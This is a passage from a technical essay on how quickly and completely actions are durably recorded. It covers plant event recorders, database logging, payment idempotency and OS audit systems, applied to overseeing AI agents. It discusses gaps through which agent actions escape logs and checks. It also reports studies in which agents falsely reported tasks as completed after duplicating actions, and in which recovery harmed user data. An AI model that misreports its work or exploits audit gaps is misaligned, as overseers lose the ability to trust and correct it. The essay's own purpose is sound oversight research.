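The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by asking every plant what two kinds of recorder could do after a shutdown. A sequence-of-events recorder logs the time of each change in on-off signals, such as a breaker opening. A time history recorder samples quantities such as pressure and temperature at intervals. One plant's reply lists more than 3,500 signals for its sequence-of-events recorder and 192 for its time history recorder. An automatic reactor shutdown triggers a report from the time history recorder, and staff can also request one.

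Modern sequence-of-events recorders commonly timestamp changes to the millisecond. The recorder adds the timestamp when it detects the change, before the entry joins any queue, so an entry that prints late still shows the right time. The queue needs enough memory to hold entries until they print. If all 3,500 signals at that plant changed once, a printer as slow as the one at Three Mile Island would take almost four hours to print the entries.

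The regulator's reviewers checked the replies against guidelines that recommended plants be able to distinguish events about 100 milliseconds apart, a looser standard than one millisecond. The guidelines also recommended sampling other measurements every 10 seconds. The time history had to run from five minutes before the shutdown to 10 minutes after it. The recorders needed an uninterruptible power source, but it did not have to meet the standard for safety equipment.

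Regulatory Guide 1.97 covers instruments for following a serious accident, and the regulator was already revising it when Rogovin and Frampton wrote. Its third revision, from 1983, calls for standby power for the most important instruments, with batteries where even a brief interruption would be unacceptable. A dedicated recorder must continuously show any trend that operators need to see immediately. For other readings, a computer may store the data and display them on request, and periodic sampling is acceptable if it is unlikely to miss a significant change. The fifth revision, from 2019, endorses IEEE 497-2016, an industry standard that adds instruments for use after the fuel has been damaged.

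A separate federal rule comes closest to limiting the delay before data is copied off-site. Under the Emergency Response Data System, operating plants send selected measurements to the regulator's operations centre. The rule, as it stood in 2025, requires a system that can send all available measurements every 15 to 60 seconds. A fire or flood at the plant would then leave the off-site copy missing about a minute of data.

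But that limit applies only once the link is running, and a plant has up to an hour to start it after declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. The declaration may also come late. Staff at Three Mile Island declared an emergency almost three hours after the pumps stopped, when the core was already badly damaged. A link started on that declaration would have missed the most important part of the accident.

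These requirements mostly concern how finely a plant measures and how it powers its recorders. Only the data link requirement gives a figure for the time between an event and its durable record.

### Why a plant can tolerate late records

A plant can operate without such a number because its automatic protection acts on sensor signals and does not use the log. At Three Mile Island, the emergency water pumps started within a second of the main pumps' failure. The relief valve opened three seconds after the turbine stopped, when pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch. Five seconds later, pressure reached 2,355 and the reactor shut down. The alarm printer could have typed about two lines by then, but the shutdown did not depend on it.

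The accident became serious afterwards, when people were making the decisions. The operators took a high reading from one instrument to mean that the cooling system was filling up with water. They followed their written procedures and cut back the emergency injection that would have kept the core covered. The protection could work without the log, but only if the operators left it alone, and they had to judge the plant's condition from the information they had. A prompt printout probably would not have changed their minds, since they misread a gauge in front of them.

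The Chernobyl reactor had less protection. Its control rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and in some conditions they initially sped up the reaction. The danger depended on the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the amount of absorption still in the core, measured in control rods. The operating rules set a minimum of 15, but a low margin did not trigger an alarm or automatic shutdown, and the central computer calculated the margin only from time to time. After the accident, specialists working at another power station calculated from the magnetic tape that the margin at 01:22:30 had been eight.

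In this case a late record mattered for safety because the designers relied on operators to enforce a limit using a number that was always out of date. According to the IAEA account, the remedies included recalculating the margin every five minutes instead of every 15, and doubling the minimum to 30 rods. Engineers also developed a separate shutdown system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds, which is the only one of these changes that reduces the reliance on someone reading a number in time.

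An AI agent can have the same kind of protection. A harness that refuses any refund above $500 will do so whether or not the log is working. This holds only for actions that pass through the check, and Toyoda and colleagues found several routes around such checks. It also holds only for rules that apply to each request separately. If the harness instead limits total refunds for the day, and calculates the total from a log that runs 10 seconds behind, an agent paying 30 refunds a minute can make five more before the total catches up. At $450 each, those refunds would exceed the limit by $2,250. The daily limit then relies on old data, as Chernobyl's safety limit on reactivity margin did.

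Engineers can avoid this by keeping a running total that the harness updates before each payment. Writing the limits is harder. Reactor designers know that pressure above a certain figure is dangerous whatever the cause, but no figure separates a proper refund from an improper one, or an email a customer asked for from one that reveals someone else's data. Where nobody can write such a rule in advance, a person or a monitoring program has to read the record of what the agent is doing, so a late record delays the protection too.

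Investigators can also reconstruct less from an agent's log with gaps than from a plant's. Pressure and temperature usually change gradually, and physics limits what can have happened between two readings, so analysts could model the Chernobyl accident across the gaps in its records. An agent's actions are separate choices. An agent working at 30 actions a minute would take 120 in a four-minute gap, the length of DREG's first interruption, and investigators could infer little about them from the entries on either side. They would need an independent record to fill the gap.

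## What theory guarantees about actions and their records

A database that loses power in the middle of a change can use its log to restart with nothing half done. Engineers worked out this method decades ago, but it requires control over everything the log describes, which an AI agent does not have.

### Write-ahead logging

A transaction is a group of changes that must either all happen or all fail. Moving $100 between two bank accounts takes two changes, one to each balance, and a crash between them could make $100 disappear. A database changes its data in memory first and later copies it to disk in blocks called pages, so after a crash the disk may hold one new balance and one old one.

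Write-ahead logging prevents the damage by setting the order of the writes. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a version that became the standard for disk-based databases. Before the database overwrites a page on disk, it must write a log entry to durable storage with enough information to undo the change. Before it reports a transaction as committed (final), it must also have written all of that transaction's log entries to durable storage, with enough information to redo the changes.

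After a crash, the database reads the log and repeats every change that is missing from the disk. It then undoes the changes made by transactions that never committed. In the transfer example, both accounts get their new balances if the log has a commit entry and go back to their old balances if it doesn't.

The repair must also work if another crash interrupts it. Each log entry has a number, and each page stores the number of the last entry applied to it, so the database can tell which changes a page already contains. Without those numbers, it might apply an entry such as "add 5" twice. The database also logs each undo step, so a second restart does not reverse the repair.

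The database first writes log entries to a memory buffer, and a crash destroys any that are still there. This does no harm, because the changes those entries describe cannot yet be on disk, and the database has not yet reported the transaction as committed. A crash therefore cannot leave a committed transaction without its log entries.

### Group commit

Waiting for the disk limits how fast a database can work. If each write takes 10 milliseconds and each transaction needs its own write, the database can commit only 100 transactions a second. Group commit lets several transactions share one write, so with 50 in each group, the same disk can handle 5,000 a second.

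Under group commit, each transaction still waits until its own entry is durable, so the method adds delay but doesn't risk losing any confirmed transaction. Shaw reproduced lost decisions with a PostgreSQL setting that instead confirms a transaction before its entry is durable.

On modern hardware, most of the delay may come from grouping commits. In *Moving on From Group Commit*, Nguyen, Alhomssi and colleagues (2025) measured a solid-state drive that wrote four kilobytes in about 11 microseconds. When they ran LeanStore, a fast research database, under heavy load, executing a transaction took 12 microseconds, but committing it took about 1.8 seconds. Writing the log took only 8% of that time. For the rest, transactions queued for the next group or waited for a single thread to check whether the transactions they depended on had committed. When the researchers let each worker write its own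 small batches and do its own checks, the delay fell below a millisecond.

These drives have capacitors that keep them powered long enough to save their data in an outage, and the test bypassed the file system. An agent harness that writes to an ordinary file has neither advantage.

### Effects outside the database

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates "protected" actions, which a database can undo or redo, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. Its examples of real actions are operating a cash dispenser and moving an aeroplane's wing surfaces. Sending an email is also a real action.

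Gray's rule is to postpone real actions until the transaction commits, so that a cash machine doesn't pay out on a withdrawal that the database later cancels. Before the commit, the database only lists the actions in its log. It carries them out afterward, and each has a number so that the receiving side can discard repeats if a crash interrupts the list.

Postponement doesn't help if the decision was wrong. The only remedy then is a compensating action, such as paying an underpaid employee the difference. Gray gives the example of a travel agent whose customer cancels a trip. The airline, the hotel and the car rental company have each committed their part, so the agent has to cancel the bookings one by one. He proposes that each step log the action that would compensate for it, even if that is only a message asking a person for help.

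*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It points out that an agent often cannot undo effects outside itself because it does not own them.

### Holding effects until the records are durable

Fault-tolerance researchers call a closely related difficulty the output commit problem. It arises in programs that periodically save their state and, after a crash, restart from the last save. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, give the example of a cash machine, which cannot take back money it has dispensed. If the program restarts from a point before it decided to pay, it may pay again or have no record of having paid. So before the program sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the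 state it is sending from.

One way to recover that state is to replay the program from a log. This works only if the log contains every event that could have turned out differently, such as a message from outside. For an AI agent, these events usually include the model's replies, because the same model may choose a different action when asked again. The harness therefore has to save each reply before acting on it. Otherwise, an agent that restarts after paying one supplier may pay a different one, with no record of the first payment.

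Most writes have no immediate effect on anyone outside the computer, so a program doesn't need to wait for the disk after each one. Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues built a Linux file system called xsyncfs that delays only a program's outward effects (*Rethink the Sync*, 2006). The program continues as soon as it has handed over its data. The operating system tracks which programs and files depend on data that is not yet on disk, and holds back anything those programs send to the screen or the network until the data is on disk.

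When the system is holding output, it writes to disk immediately. Otherwise, it writes every five seconds. A crash can therefore erase several seconds of internal work, but nobody outside the system has seen a result that depended on that work.

"Rethink the Sync" compares xsyncfs with a standard Linux file system in two modes, one that lets programs continue before their writes reach the disk and one that makes them wait for every write.

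| Test | Cost compared with never waiting | Gain compared with waiting for every write |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and changing thousands of small files | Within 7% | More than 100 times faster |
| Unpacking and building a web server | Within 3% | More than 11 times faster |
| Serving web pages | Within 8% | 7% higher throughput |

Waiting added an average of at most 33 milliseconds to web requests. This figure comes from computers with spinning disks, so the delay would probably be shorter on a modern drive.

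Nightingale and colleagues also tested the guarantee by cutting the power to a computer that wrote data continuously and sent a message to a second computer after each write. With its usual settings, the standard file system lost data already reported to the second computer, even when the program had requested that each write go to disk, because the drive had put the data in its own temporary memory and reported the write as finished. The new file system lost none of the data reported to the second computer.

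An agent on such a system could read, plan and draft without waiting, and only its emails and payments would pause. Everything the harness wrote before a payment would be durably stored by the time the payment left the computer. But the file system tracks dependencies on only one computer, and it cannot supply entries the harness never wrote or record a payment's outcome in advance.

### An agent pays an invoice

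Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,200. The harness writes an intent record with the invoice number, payee and amount, and waits until the record is durable. It then sends the payment request to the bank. The bank pays and replies, and the harness writes an outcome record stating what happened. A crash can occur at any point in this sequence.

| When the harness crashes | What the log holds after the restart | Has the bank paid? |
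|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is durable | Nothing | No |
| After the intent record, before the payment | Intent record only | No |
| After the payment, before the outcome record is durable | Intent record only | Yes |
| After the outcome record is durable | Both records | Yes |

If the log is empty, the agent can safely start again, but only because the harness waited for the intent record before contacting the bank. If the harness had sent the request first, an empty log could also mean that the money had already been sent.

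If the log has an intent record but no outcome record, the agent can't tell from it whether the payment went through, because the log is the same either way. If the agent pays again, the supplier may receive $2,400, but if it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may receive nothing.

A lost reply has the same effect without a crash. The harness is still running, but it has only an error message saying that the bank did not answer in time. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail for agents with an entry before each action, one after it, and one if it fails. An investigator can then see both intent and outcome, as long as they don't take a timeout in the error entry as proof that nothing happened. In Yu's sample code, the entry before an action holds the time, session and function name. To check whether a payment went through, the harness would also need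 the payee and the amount.

Durable intent records let an investigator identify every payment whose outcome is missing from the log after a crash, and ask the bank about it. Suppose the harness saves each intent record before sending the payment but buffers outcome records for a fixed time W, and the bank takes a time *d* to reply. At λ payments a minute, a crash leaves an average of λ(W + *d*) payments without a recorded outcome, with W and *d* in minutes. For 30 payments a minute, a 10-second buffer and a one-second reply, that is 5.5 payments. If the harness also saves each outcome record as soon as the bank replies, the average falls to about half a payment.

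### Settling a payment in doubt

The most dependable remedy is a unique request identifier, called an idempotency key. The harness stores it in the intent record and sends it with the payment. The bank keeps a list of the identifiers it has handled. If one arrives again, the bank returns the original result without moving money again.

After the restart, the harness sends the same request with the same identifier. The bank pays if it never received the original, or returns the receipt if it has already paid. Either way, the supplier gets $1,200 and the harness can write its outcome record.

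Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this works even when the original request is still on its way or the network delivers it twice. The proof assumes that the service carries out each identifier at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome, and that the harness retries until it gets an answer. The identifier must come from the stored intent record, because if the restarted agent makes up a new one, the bank will treat the request as a new payment.

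Without identifiers, the harness can check with the bank whether the invoice has been paid. This check is enough if the bank's answer is up to date and no request is still in transit. Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that the invoice is paid exactly once when a request may be delayed for an unknown time.

The proof compares two situations after a request times out. In one, the network has lost the request. In the other, the request is delayed in a queue and the bank will act on it later. Until the bank acts, every query returns "no payment" in both situations. An agent whose policy guarantees that the invoice is paid within a time T if the request was lost must send a second request within that time. It sees the same answers if the request is only delayed, so it sends a second request then too. If the delay is long enough, the bank pays the second request and later the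 first.

Waiting solves this if the bank guarantees that it will either act on a request within time D or drop it. If the bank's payment list can be out of date by up to L, the harness waits D + L after the timeout and then checks the list. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Li tested nine AI models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models nearly always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 56% when the request was still on its way. Letting agents attach an identifier to every kind of write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the identifier off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

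Agents also reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something. If the harness bases its outcome record on the agent's report, the log may show one payment when the bank made two.

Preventing duplicate actions doesn't establish whether the original action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's harness at chosen points while it changed records in a separate test database. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version of the harness never repeated an effect, while three simpler versions each did so in 117. Xu then switched off the step in which the restarted harness queries the database. The harness still produced no duplicates, because it did not repeat unfinished actions, but without the query it could not determine the outcome of any of the 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash.

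The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without stored evidence, so when Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved.

Agents can do other harm while recovering. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write blocks of code containing several changes. When a block fails partway, the agent rewrites it and carries on. They estimate that recovery causes harm after 24.6% of these partial failures. Two-thirds of the harmful cases duplicated an effect, and the rest deleted a user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. A request identifier does not prevent the wrong order, because the order is a new request.

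Some services offer neither identifiers nor a usable query. One social network in Li's simulation has no way to list past posts, so an agent whose post times out cannot tell whether it appeared. The operator then has to decide whether repeating the action or omitting it would be worse. Sending a safety warning twice is probably better than not sending it at all, but most people would want an agent to ask before it risks paying an invoice twice.

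### Why the harness cannot do this alone

The payment happens in the bank's systems, and the harness writes the record to its own disk. No single write covers both, so one must come first, and a crash can always happen between them. If the record comes first, the log may list a payment that never happened, and if the payment comes first, it may go unrecorded. Extra log entries don't fix this, because there is still a moment when the bank has made the payment and the harness hasn't recorded it.

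A database avoids this when the action and its record are both inside it. If a shop's agent adds store credit to a customer's account, one transaction can change the balance and write the audit entry, and a single commit entry makes both final.

Separate systems can get the same result through two-phase commit if they all take part. A coordinator asks each system whether it is ready to commit. A system that agrees can no longer back out, and the coordinator then announces the decision. Gray compares this to a wedding, where the minister asks both partners before pronouncing them married. In the invoice example, the bank would have to set the money aside and wait for the decision, even if the harness was down.

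Gray's list of postponed actions also requires help from the receiving system. A database can store an email and the instruction to send it in one transaction, but a separate program then has to pass the email to a mail server. If that program crashes, its own log cannot show whether the server accepted the message.

### Why an intact log may be incomplete

All of these methods assume that the harness tries to record each action. Zhao's example of two email histories with identical logs illustrates why an auditor cannot check this from the log alone. The full proof rests on four premises:

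- The agent's side, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes and may sign its own log. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen.
- An independent writer, such as a bank, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the agent's side cannot change those records.
- A sound rule for judging a claim answers "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Otherwise it answers "undecidable".
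- The independent records that the rule uses could miss a violation. In any possible history, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing them.

Suppose it is true that a person approved every payment the agent made in March. As in the email example, the premises allow a second history with the same records but one unapproved payment that month. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable", because "contradicted" would be wrong for the first history and "supported" would be wrong for the second. If the claim is false instead, "supported" is wrong anyway. So under these premises, no sound rule can ever return "supported".

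Signatures and hash chains are also the same in both histories. A copy of the chain's latest fingerprint, kept by an outside party, would expose later changes to the entries it covers, but not the omission. Numbering the entries fails for the same reason if the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and false entries.

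Refuting the claim is much easier. It is false if the bank's records show even one payment by the agent that has no approval in the approval log, whatever other records are missing. The approval log must be complete for the relevant period, though. In one of Zhao's examples, the operator lost the approval records for the hour in question when moving them to new storage. The missing approval might have been among them, so the verdict for that action is "undecidable". A violation visible in the payment itself, such as an amount above a fixed limit, can be detected without the approval log.

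The assumption that the agent's side never invents entries is generous, since software can record an action that failed. Without that assumption, a signed log would still be open to omissions, and to false entries as well. Refutation would be weaker, because an entry in the agent's log would no longer prove that the action took place. An investigator would need the bank's record for that too.

To support the claim, an auditor needs independent records that would show any violation. The proof shows that such records are necessary, but they may not be sufficient. A mail gateway's log, for example, covers every email only if the agent has no other way to send one.

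Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log with a suitable independent record, where one exists, and checking each for entries missing from the other. For example, if the agent logged an intent to make a payment but the bank has no matching entry, and no request can still be in transit, the payment did not happen. A payment that appears only in the bank's records is harder to explain, like the fourth email in Zhao's worked case. A person may have made it, and giving the agent its own account would make that easier to rule out.

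## Experiments on operating-system audit logs

An agent can bypass its harness, and a single tool call can run a script that performs hundreds of actions. Most of these actions still go through the operating system, which can keep its own log. That log is an independent record as long as neither the agent nor its harness can control it. Security researchers have measured how long log entries stay at risk, how many are lost when a machine is busy, and how much logging slows other programs.

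### What the log records

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. These requests are called system calls. An audit log has an entry for each system call that the administrator has chosen to log, with the time, the program and user responsible, and details of the request. In *CUSTOS*, Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues point out that application logs contain what a developer decided to write, whereas the operating system logs calls regardless of the application's code. A background process that the harness has lost track of would therefore still appear in the audit log.

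Audit systems send their entries in batches because there are too many to send individually. In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, memcached, a program that websites use to keep frequently used data in memory, generated 487,000 entries a second. Sending 512 bytes, enough for a typical entry, took 19 microseconds over a solid-state drive's fastest connection and 90 microseconds over USB. Sending one second's entries individually would therefore take more than nine seconds over the fast connection and about 44 seconds over USB. Sending a megabyte at once took only 0.5 milliseconds over the fast connection and 4.4 milliseconds over USB.

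### HardLog's two-tier rule

HardLog, the system by Ahmad and colleagues, makes only rare, critical events wait. It treats 11 system calls as critical. These calls start programs or processes, trace other processes, or change permissions, and earlier studies had found that most attacks depend on them. The other 33 calls it logs mainly handle files and network connections.

The operating system first puts every entry in a one-megabyte buffer. If the system call is critical, the program pauses while HardLog sends the whole buffer to a separate storage device and waits for confirmation. Otherwise the program continues, and a background task sends the entry shortly afterwards.

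The researchers built the device from $120 worth of parts and connected it by USB. It accepts new log entries but deletes existing ones only when the administrator sends an authenticated command. It confirms entries when they reach its memory, so if the main supply fails, it needs about a second of backup power to finish writing them.

The maximum delay for a non-critical entry is 2*t* + *c*, where *t* is the longest time it takes to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and *c* is the time it takes to free the processor and the connection. *t* is doubled because an entry that arrives just after a transfer has started must wait for that transfer and then for its own. With a one-megabyte buffer, *t* is about 6 milliseconds. The researchers ran 12 threads that generated entries as fast as they could, and the delay stayed below 15 milliseconds in all 1,000 runs. With a 10-megabyte buffer,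 the delay reached 83 milliseconds.

The buffer also limits how much an intruder could erase. Entries take up 200 to 1,024 bytes each, so one megabyte holds roughly 1,000 to 5,000 of them. When the buffer is full, programs wait until there is room. If the device itself runs out of space, HardLog fails closed, blocking any program that makes a logged call until the administrator frees space.

In tests on eight programs, including a web browser, a web server, databases and a file compressor, HardLog caused an average slowdown of 6.3%. Auditd, the standard Linux audit program, slowed them by 9.5%, although it stores its entries on the machine's own unprotected disk. HardLog slowed Memcached by 10% but Redis, a similar program, by 48%.

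Critical calls were rare, so waiting for them added little delay. Seven of the eight programs made fewer than 20 a second. The eighth, GNU Octave, a program for numerical calculations, made 73 a second, mostly to start other programs, and ran slower with HardLog than with auditd.

HardLog's guarantee assumes that the operating system logs correctly until an intruder takes control of it, and that the intruder can neither break into the device nor physically reach it. Entries written after the takeover have no value as evidence.

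### Logging every call without delay

A year later, three of HardLog's designers helped write a critique of it. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that a 15-millisecond delay can be too long. The HardLog paper had assumed that an intruder needs a few hundred milliseconds to erase entries, but erasing them took about 5 milliseconds on the test machine used for the critique.

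Their second objection is that common audit rules miss most of the system calls that exploits use. They collected 164 published programs that exploit flaws in Linux, listed the system calls in each, and checked which calls seven common sets of audit rules would log. The best set, which HardLog and other academic systems use, covered an average of 15.4% of the calls. The other six averaged between 9.8% and 14.7%.

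These are percentages of calls, and an investigator may need only a few logged calls to notice an attack. Under the academic rules, 153 of the 164 programs would have left at least one log entry. But under five of the seven rule sets, more than 40% of the programs would have left none. Faster storage would not recover the missing calls, because the rules exclude them from the log.

The same gap appears with SQLite, an ordinary database, which reads and writes its files mostly through two calls that the academic rules omit. In one test, those rules produced an 11-megabyte log of SQLite's activity, while logging every call produced 5.9 gigabytes, even though that log used a much more compact format.

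The 164 programs used 146 different system calls, so Gandhi and colleagues concluded that an audit system should log all 146. Auditd can do this, but it made memcached take more than three times as long. Their system, OmniLog, shortens the entries to about a sixth of their usual size and copies each one to a part of memory that the operating system cannot reach. The copy takes about a third of a microsecond on a fast processor, so every call can wait for it. OmniLog writes the entries to disk later, in batches.

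An intruder who takes over the operating system therefore cannot erase earlier entries. However, the entries are still in memory, so a power cut can destroy them. OmniLog intercepts shutdowns and restarts ordered by software and saves its entries first, but it cannot do this when the power fails suddenly. HardLog's device has backup power for this reason.

OmniLog slowed eight programs by an average of 3.2% on one type of processor and 3.6% on another, compared with about 29% for auditd logging the same calls. SQLite was again the exception, dropping from more than 550,000 calls a second on each processor core without logging to about 295,000 with OmniLog. The prototypes also had no way for an administrator to retrieve the log, which a working system would need.

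### Entries lost under load

When their buffers are full, HardLog and OmniLog make programs wait, while many other systems keep the programs running and discard log entries. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) measured these losses while testing Nitro, a system that detects changes to a log but does not prevent them.

Nitro and the auditor start with the same secret. For each entry, Nitro uses a secret key to compute a short code, combines the code with a running tag, and immediately replaces the key. An intruder who later takes control finds only the newest key, which can't be used to forge codes for earlier entries. The auditor can recompute the tag from the original secret and check whether it matches. Nitro also periodically saves an encrypted copy of the tag, so the auditor can tell how much of an altered log is still intact.

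Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, an earlier system that also detects tampering, and eAudit, a fast logger that does not. They also added Nitro's codes to eAudit without redesigning it. The table shows the share of entries lost in three of their seven stress tests, each averaged over 30 runs.

| System | Compiling the Linux kernel | Simulated mail server | Constant reading and writing |
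|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 30.9% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's codes | 9.8% | 35.7% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | 0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | 0% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

QuickLog2 builds on auditd, which discards entries when it cannot keep up. Nitro loses fewer entries because each processor core computes its own codes, its entries average 24 bytes instead of auditd's 850, and it moves them in larger, less frequent batches. In the stress tests, Nitro used a tenth to a twenty-fifth of the extra processor time that earlier systems did.

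Sending entries in batches lengthens the delay before they reach the log. Each core passes its entries to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds, and once a second the buffer passes them to the program that writes the log. An entry can spend more than a second in memory, where a crash would destroy it. When the researchers tried 1,764 combinations of buffer sizes and intervals, very short intervals reduced losses but slowed the machine, while long intervals or small buffers risked overflow.

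Nitro detected every alteration in 20 repetitions of two simulated break-ins and correctly identified the intact entries. In these tests it stored an encrypted tag with every entry, but it normally stores one only occasionally, so an auditor would usually know less precisely where the alteration began. Nitro also cannot recover anything an intruder has deleted.

A variant called Nitro-R reduces the load by dropping any entry that repeats an earlier one from the same process within a second. It removed 88% of entries in the stress tests and about half with everyday programs. The researchers report no loss for this version, but only because they do not count the dropped repeats as lost. An investigator may need those repeats to find out whether an agent sent the same request once or twice.

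Auditing tools built for other purposes can lose even more. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared tools that record which programs used which files and connections. The four that turn these records into a graph all lost 90% to 100% of their entries in most tests. One of them, SPADE, slowed programs by 13.4% and lost at least 91% of its entries. According to the study, these tools shouldn't be judged by their slowdown alone, because a tool that discards most of its entries, or logs only a few kinds of event, has less work to do.

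### Long delays on a quiet machine

*Sealing the Window* (Mishra and Sekar) found that a logging system can be slow because too little is happening. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island fell behind for the opposite reason, when too many alarms arrived at once.

They measured delays by checking once a second how far the newest log entry lagged behind the clock. On a busy machine, auditd and another common tool, Sysdig, were one to 10 seconds behind, while eAudit had a median delay of about 75 milliseconds. The researchers then noticed a much longer delay in eAudit when their test program failed to start during one run. On a nearly idle machine, eAudit's median delay was about seven seconds, and a few delays approached 100 seconds.

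eAudit's first buffer was designed to hold entries for no more than 16 milliseconds, but entries could wait longer if a processor core went idle. Each core had its own buffer and checked the time limit only when it handled another system call, so an idle core's last entries stayed in the buffer until its next call.

Mishra and Sekar changed eAudit so that any core could empty another's buffer. In their system, WinSeal, each system call also triggers a check of one other core's buffer. This is enough on a busy machine, but with 16 cores and one call every 10 milliseconds, a buffer might wait 160 milliseconds to be checked. A small background program therefore wakes every two milliseconds and triggers a check of all the buffers if there have been too few system calls to cover them.

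WinSeal sends its entries to a remote server. Its median delay was under one millisecond when the machine was busy and 3.6 milliseconds when it was idle, and 90% of delays were under five milliseconds. The three fastest break-ins the researchers tested took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds, so the margin is narrow. Gandhi and colleagues' figure of about 5 milliseconds would nearly eliminate it, although the two teams timed different steps. The researchers measured WinSeal's delays on one machine with a working network, whereas HardLog's design enforces its limit of 15 milliseconds. If the network fails, WinSeal's entries stay on the machine until the connection is restored.

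WinSeal can also add a code to each entry, as Nitro does, to reveal tampering during an outage. It numbers each entry on creation and uses that number to choose the key. If a buffer later drops entry 5,001, the auditor sees the gap and can still verify entry 5,002. In the earlier systems, one lost entry makes every later one fail verification, so an auditor may be unable to tell an overloaded machine from a break-in. Calls that WinSeal never captured leave no gap in the numbering.

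### Comparing the systems

| System | Delay before an entry is safe from an intruder | Loss under load | System calls logged | Average slowdown | Special hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | None for 11 calls, under 15 ms for 33 | None; programs wait | 44 | 6.3% | Separate storage device |
| OmniLog | None | None; programs wait | All | 3.2% to 3.6% | Processor with isolated memory, protected drive |
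| eAudit | Median of 75 ms when busy, 7 seconds when idle | 0% to 4.9% | 81 | 8.4% | None |
| Nitro | Can exceed a second, but changes are detectable | 0% to 2.2% | 68 | About 6% | None |
| WinSeal | Under 5 ms in 90% of measurements | No figure given | Same as eAudit | 9.5%, or 15% with codes | None, but needs a remote server |

The delays for eAudit and Nitro cover only the time until an entry leaves memory, so an intruder could still delete it from the local disk afterwards. HardLog and OmniLog also require changes to the operating system, which may be a greater obstacle than the hardware for a company that runs standard Linux.

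The slowdowns are not directly comparable because each team chose its own programs and workloads. Three of the studies measured auditd's average slowdown, which was 9.5% in HardLog's tests, about 29% in OmniLog's and more than 300% in WinSeal's. HardLog's tests logged 44 system calls, OmniLog's logged all system calls, and WinSeal's used much heavier workloads.

QuickLog2's slowdown depends heavily on the workload. Its designers reported a slowdown of around 10%, based partly on a Redis test that produced 4,000 events a second. Mishra and Sekar got similar results at that rate. When they raised the load to hundreds of thousands of events a second, programs took several times as long on one core and about 30 times as long on eight.

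### From system calls to an agent's actions

None of these experiments ran an AI agent, though some of the workloads resemble an agent's work. A coding agent may compile software, a workload in which QuickLog2 lost 31% of its entries and Nitro lost none. The agent's machine may also be almost idle between tool calls, while the agent waits for the model to reply. eAudit took seconds to save an entry on a nearly idle machine, so a test under heavy load alone could miss the longest delays in logging an agent's actions.

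A system call also shows little about what an action means. Suppose an agent refunds a customer $450 over an encrypted connection. The audit log may show that a program connected to the payment provider and sent 2,000 bytes, but a refund of $4,500 would look the same. If the agent deletes a database hosted by another company, the local log shows only that the machine sent a message, because the system calls that delete the data run on that company's computers.

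The share of lost entries also does not give the share of lost actions, because one action, such as a refund, may produce dozens of system calls. If Nitro lost 2.2% of entries independently, it would almost never lose all the entries for one refund, but it would lose the entry showing the connection to the payment provider about once in 45 refunds. But overloaded buffers tend to drop entries in runs, so a single burst could remove every entry for a refund. The experiments counted lost entries without grouping them by action, so they do not show how often this would happen.

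## Experiments on the records AI agents keep

An operating system's log may show that an agent's machine sent 2,000 bytes to a payment provider, but investigators usually need the agent harness's log to learn that those bytes were a $450 refund. Experiments published in 2026 tested whether investigators can trust the harness's log and what remains of it after a crash.

### Who writes the log

The harness passes every message between the model and its tools, which makes it the easiest place to keep a log. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system for returning an agent to an earlier point in its work. The system's log has one line for each model call or tool call. The line for a tool call holds the tool's name, arguments, returned value and any error.

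Under this arrangement, the audited software writes its own record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework, and found none. Thirteen had no such record, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. In one of those three, the framework also computed the checksum that protected the log. A language model did this review and quoted the source code behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that fully met the test. No person rechecked these particular verdicts.

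### One call, a thousand deletions

Suppose an agent writes a script to delete 1,000 files, then runs it with a single tool call. The harness logs one entry, containing the script and perhaps the word "done". If the script selects files by a rule, such as everything older than 30 days, the entry does not name the deleted files, and nobody can rerun the rule to see which ones matched.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from an agent runtime built at Meta. One logged intent contained a loop over 816 folders. The script finished in 0.36 seconds, and the result entry gave only the number of folders. This script computed checksums and did no harm, but one that deleted the folders could have left an equally short entry.

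The logged command may also differ from the one that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies commands that change between the model and the computer. For example, some command shells treat an exclamation mark as a reference to an earlier command and try to insert that command in its place. Two Qwen2.5 models encountered this problem in 26 test episodes, and in five of those the agent wrongly confirmed that the task had succeeded.

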